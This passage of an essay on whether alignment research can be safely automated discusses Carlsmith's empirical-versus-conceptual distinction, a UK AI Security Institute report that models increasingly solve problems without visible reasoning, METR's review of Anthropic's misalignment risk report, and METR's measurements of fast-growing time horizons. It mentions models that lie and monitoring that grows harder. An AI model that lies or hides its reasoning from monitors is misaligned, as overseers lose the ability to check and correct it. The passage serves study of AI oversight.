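How much of this matters depends on the kind of alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith separates empirical work, which experiments can check, from conceptual work, which relies mostly on argument. Empirical work includes testing whether a new training method makes a model lie less often. Conceptual work includes deciding what could go wrong with a much more capable AI, and whether a result from today's models is evidence about such an AI.

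Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate empirical alignment research much better than the other kind, and hopes they can use it to get trustworthy help with the other kind. For example, researchers could study how models that learn from easily checked tasks behave on tasks that are hard to check. Clymer had to answer this question, and experiments can partly address it. Researchers could choose tasks whose answers they know, hide the answers during training, and see how well the model does.

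The two kinds of work are hard to separate when someone has to make a decision. Suppose an AI proposes a training method, and a careful experiment shows that it cuts lying by 90% in current models. People can confirm this result by repeating the experiment. Before they use the method on a more capable model, they also have to decide whether the remaining lies are the ones that matter, and whether the new model might lie more skilfully. Yudkowsky expects the important failures to appear only in the move to a more capable model, where the experiment can't help.

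Carlsmith also distinguishes judging work by its result from judging it by the process that produced it. People who can't tell whether a proposal is right might still be able to tell whether the AI reasoned honestly. This may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

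### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, assessed a real argument about AI safety, though not one made by an AI, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend.

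METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR could therefore accept the conclusion even though it couldn't confirm the part about the models' goals. It relied on the models' limited ability, much as one can argue that a device holding one kilowatt-hour can't flatten a city, whatever is inside. This kind of argument stops working as models improve, and it would be useless for judging a plan from a superhuman AI. Limited ability also makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because a weak model might cause no disaster even if its safety training failed.

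The review also shows how much checkers depend on what the other side lets them see. Anthropic left some examples out of the published version. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view, even if every sentence in it was true.

METR relied here on judging how capable a model is, which is also becoming harder. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder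 tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year. To find out how long a 270-hour task takes people, METR would have to pay several people to work on it for nearly seven weeks each, and by the time they finished, the models would have improved again. METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, where a person has to judge each result. Conceptual alignment research is a task of this kind.
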